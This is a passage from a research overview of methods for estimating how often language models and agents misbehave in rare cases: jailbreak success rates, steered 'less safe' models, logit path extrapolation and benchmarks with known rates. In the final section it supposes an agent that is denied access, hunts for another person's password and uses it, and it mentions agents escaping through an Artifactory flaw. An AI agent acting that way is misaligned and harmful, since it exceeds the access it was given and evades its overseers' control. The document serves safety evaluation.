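For jailbreaks, SCARCE's average error was 2.6% when attacks made up at least one in 1,000 prompts. But the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%, so the comparison can't show that SCARCE is accurate to within a few percent. Because the method learns from known failures, its score may also be unreliable for new kinds of failure.

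### Rewriting responses one step at a time

Dorman and colleagues study rare responses to a fixed prompt. They use a model with eight million parameters that learned to write from children's stories, and ask how often it produces text that is very hard to read. Their score, φ, is a readability index based on the lengths of words and sentences. To make difficult text more common, they sample from a distorted distribution in which the probability of a response x is proportional to

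e^(−λφ(x)) × p(x).

When λ is zero, this is the model's ordinary distribution. A negative λ makes responses with high scores more likely, and the effect grows as λ becomes more negative.

The program can't draw from this distribution directly, so it uses a Markov chain, a sequence in which each response depends only on the one before. It cuts the current response at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It always accepts a new ending that raises the score, and sometimes accepts one that lowers it. In an example from a talk by Dorman and colleagues, the chain moved from "The sky is blue and cloudy. What day is it?" to "The sky is blue, radiant and dazzling." The next proposal scored 1.35 points lower. The program had an 87% chance of accepting it, which matches e^(−0.1 × 1.35), but rejected it.

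The researchers run chains at several values of λ, combine the results, and reweight them to recover the original probabilities. In the talk, they report estimates as low as one in 100 trillion from about a million samples. Random sampling would need about 100 trillion responses to produce one such case, so they claim a 100-million-fold improvement.

That factor compares the number of samples and doesn't show that the lowest estimates are correct, since random sampling can't check them. When the researchers doubled the length of their chains, some estimates for the rarest responses changed by almost 100%. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. They had also discarded samples from values of λ where the chains disagreed too much.

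Many of the high-scoring responses were nonsense, such as a rhinoceros's name that repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. They scored as hard to read only because the index counts a long string of letters as a difficult word. A search for severe misbehaviour could similarly find responses that a monitor scores highly but a person would consider harmless. Dorman and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs a score that changes smoothly, which is hard to provide when almost every response scores zero.

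### Borrowing a less safe model

A developer often has, or can make, a less safe version of its model that misbehaves frequently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes importance sampling with such a version. The researchers make the model less safe by steering it, which means adding a chosen list of numbers to its activations. They sample responses from the steered model and weight each harmful one by

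probability under the original model / probability under the steered model.

This takes 10 to 20 times fewer responses than random sampling. The weights become erratic in long responses because small differences between the steered model and the original multiply. If the two models' probabilities differ by 10% in the same direction at each of 200 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of nearly 200 million, so one response can dominate the estimate. Having the steered model write only the beginning of a response, and the original model finish it, reduces this problem.

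Logit path extrapolation, another method from 2026, uses mixtures of the two models. A language model gives each possible next token a logit, which it then converts into a probability. The method mixes the two models' logits at every token:

mixed logit = α × original logit + (1 − α) × less safe logit.

The mixture is the less safe model at α = 0 and the original model at α = 1. In tests on Qwen 3 4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, once the failure rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as α rose. If a mixture failed 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% of the time at α = 0.7, extending the line to α = 1 would give an estimated failure rate of one in 100,000 for the original model.

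The researchers tested logit path extrapolation on harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. They then checked which of these requests the model would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method distinguished these requests from the rest as well as random sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses, and better than importance sampling. But this test measures only whether the method ranks requests correctly, so it would not detect an error that made every estimate ten times too high.

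One objection is that the less safe model may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose the original model insults users with one word in one response in a million, and with another word in one response in 100,000. If the less safe model uses only the first word, the line will reflect only that word's rate and give an estimate of one insult in a million, although the true rate is 11 in a million. Importance sampling has a similar weakness, because a response that the less safe model almost never gives will usually be missing from the sample.

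One proposed remedy is to train the less safe model to produce more kinds of failure, and to limit how far the mixture can raise any token's probability above its original value. The limit would stop one common failure from crowding out the others. The method's developers liked the limit but thought it was more relevant to importance sampling. It is also unclear whether the failure rate would still follow a straight line.

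### Checking against known rates

To test these methods properly, researchers need rare behaviours whose true rates they know. To obtain these rates, *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) generated 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, one billion in total, with a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Each response was at most 50 tokens long, and a text search checked it for seven kinds of behaviour, such as profanity.

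Of the 140 combinations of prompt and behaviour, 108 occurred at least 500 times, so their rates, which range from about one in 100,000 to one in ten, are known to within about 5%. The benchmark uses 21 of these combinations. It gives each method the model and a way to recognise the behaviour, then compares the examples the method generates with real ones. A method does well if it produces every form of the behaviour in the right proportions with little computation. The benchmark doesn't directly measure the error in an estimated rate, but examples that match the real ones more closely can make importance sampling more accurate.

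No method was accurate with little compute. Methods that changed the model's instructions or steered its activations improved little after about 100,000 runs of the model. Fine-tuning the model on real examples of the behaviour caught up after about a million runs and kept improving. More elaborate training methods from earlier research did no better overall.

One comparison scores how badly each model fails to cover real examples, from 0 for a perfect match to 50 for the worst possible result. The fine-tuned model scored 3.1 after 3.7 million runs, a model with specially chosen instructions scored 25.1 after 19,000, and a steered model scored 50 after 33,000.

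Fine-tuning is of little use for estimating an unknown rate. It starts with real examples of the misbehaviour, and a developer that had sampled enough responses to collect them could already estimate the rate directly.

Xun and colleagues excluded methods that need a graded score, because most real failures either happen or don't. The results therefore provide little evidence about subset simulation or the readability experiments. But they have released all one billion responses, so others can test those methods and logit path extrapolation against the same known rates.

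### Rare prompts or rare responses?

Most of these methods estimate how rare a response is for a given prompt, or how rare a prompt is in some chosen collection.

| Method | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Tail extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Forecasts the riskiest in a larger set | Measures a probability for each prompt |
| Low-probability estimation (Wu and Hilton) | Estimates rarity under specified rules | One per prompt |
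| RARETRAP | Estimates rarity in an artificial set | One per prompt |
| *SCARCE* (jailbreak tests) | Assumes the share that are attacks | Estimates how often attacks succeed |
| Markov-chain sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | Fixed | Estimates rarity |
| Logit path extrapolation | Fixed | Estimates rarity |

Only tail extrapolation addresses both, and Jones and colleagues tested it on prompts written by a model. A developer could instead sample prompts at random from real conversations, as deployment simulation does, and estimate an elicitation probability for each one. Logit path extrapolation might estimate probabilities too small to detect with 100 responses, and tail extrapolation could then forecast the probabilities for the riskiest prompts in a full day's traffic. Dorman and colleagues suggest a similar combination. The final estimate would contain errors from both steps, and it could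 still be far too low if the traffic included a kind of prompt missing from the sample.

Xun and colleagues suggest using a language model to simulate users, so that prompts and responses vary together. A search could then find which prompts lead to a behaviour as well as what the behaviour looks like. The resulting rate would apply to the simulated users, who might ask for different things from real ones.

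### Agents in changing environments

An agent's rate of misbehaviour is an average over environments, tasks and the agent's own random choices. None of the experiments above estimated this rate for real agent runs. Among the limitations of their work, Wu and Hilton list that it covers only single-token outputs and involves no interaction with the world.

Measuring an agent's elicitation probability by repetition takes a lot of agent time. If each run lasts two hours, running 1,000 tasks 100 times each takes 200,000 agent-hours, a tenth of the daily total in the running example. The environment must also start in the same state each time, or differences between runs will partly reflect changes in the files and websites.

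If the original and less safe models act in the same environment, the probability of each reply from the environment is the same for both and cancels out of the importance sampling weight. The developer therefore needs only the probabilities of the agent's own tokens. However, a run may contain hundreds of thousands of these tokens, which makes the weights vary far more than they do for a short response.

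Dividing a failure into steps looks more practical, because an agent often has to do several things before it causes serious harm. Suppose an agent is denied access in one run in 100, searches for someone else's password in one in 100 of those, and uses the password in one in 100 of those. The combined rate is one in a million. A developer could save the state of runs that reach each step and restart them from there. With 10,000 runs at each step, the relative standard error would be about 17% under ideal conditions. Random sampling would need about 34 million complete runs for the same precision.

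This estimate would cover only one route to the harm. An agent that found an unlocked copy of the same data would never reach the password step, so its run would not count. Restarting also requires the developer to restore everything the agent could affect, including other agents and outside services. This is easier in a simulator than in a live system, but a simulator may omit the weakness that makes a failure possible. For example, a simulation without the Artifactory flaw would have given the Hugging Face agents' escape route a probability of zero.
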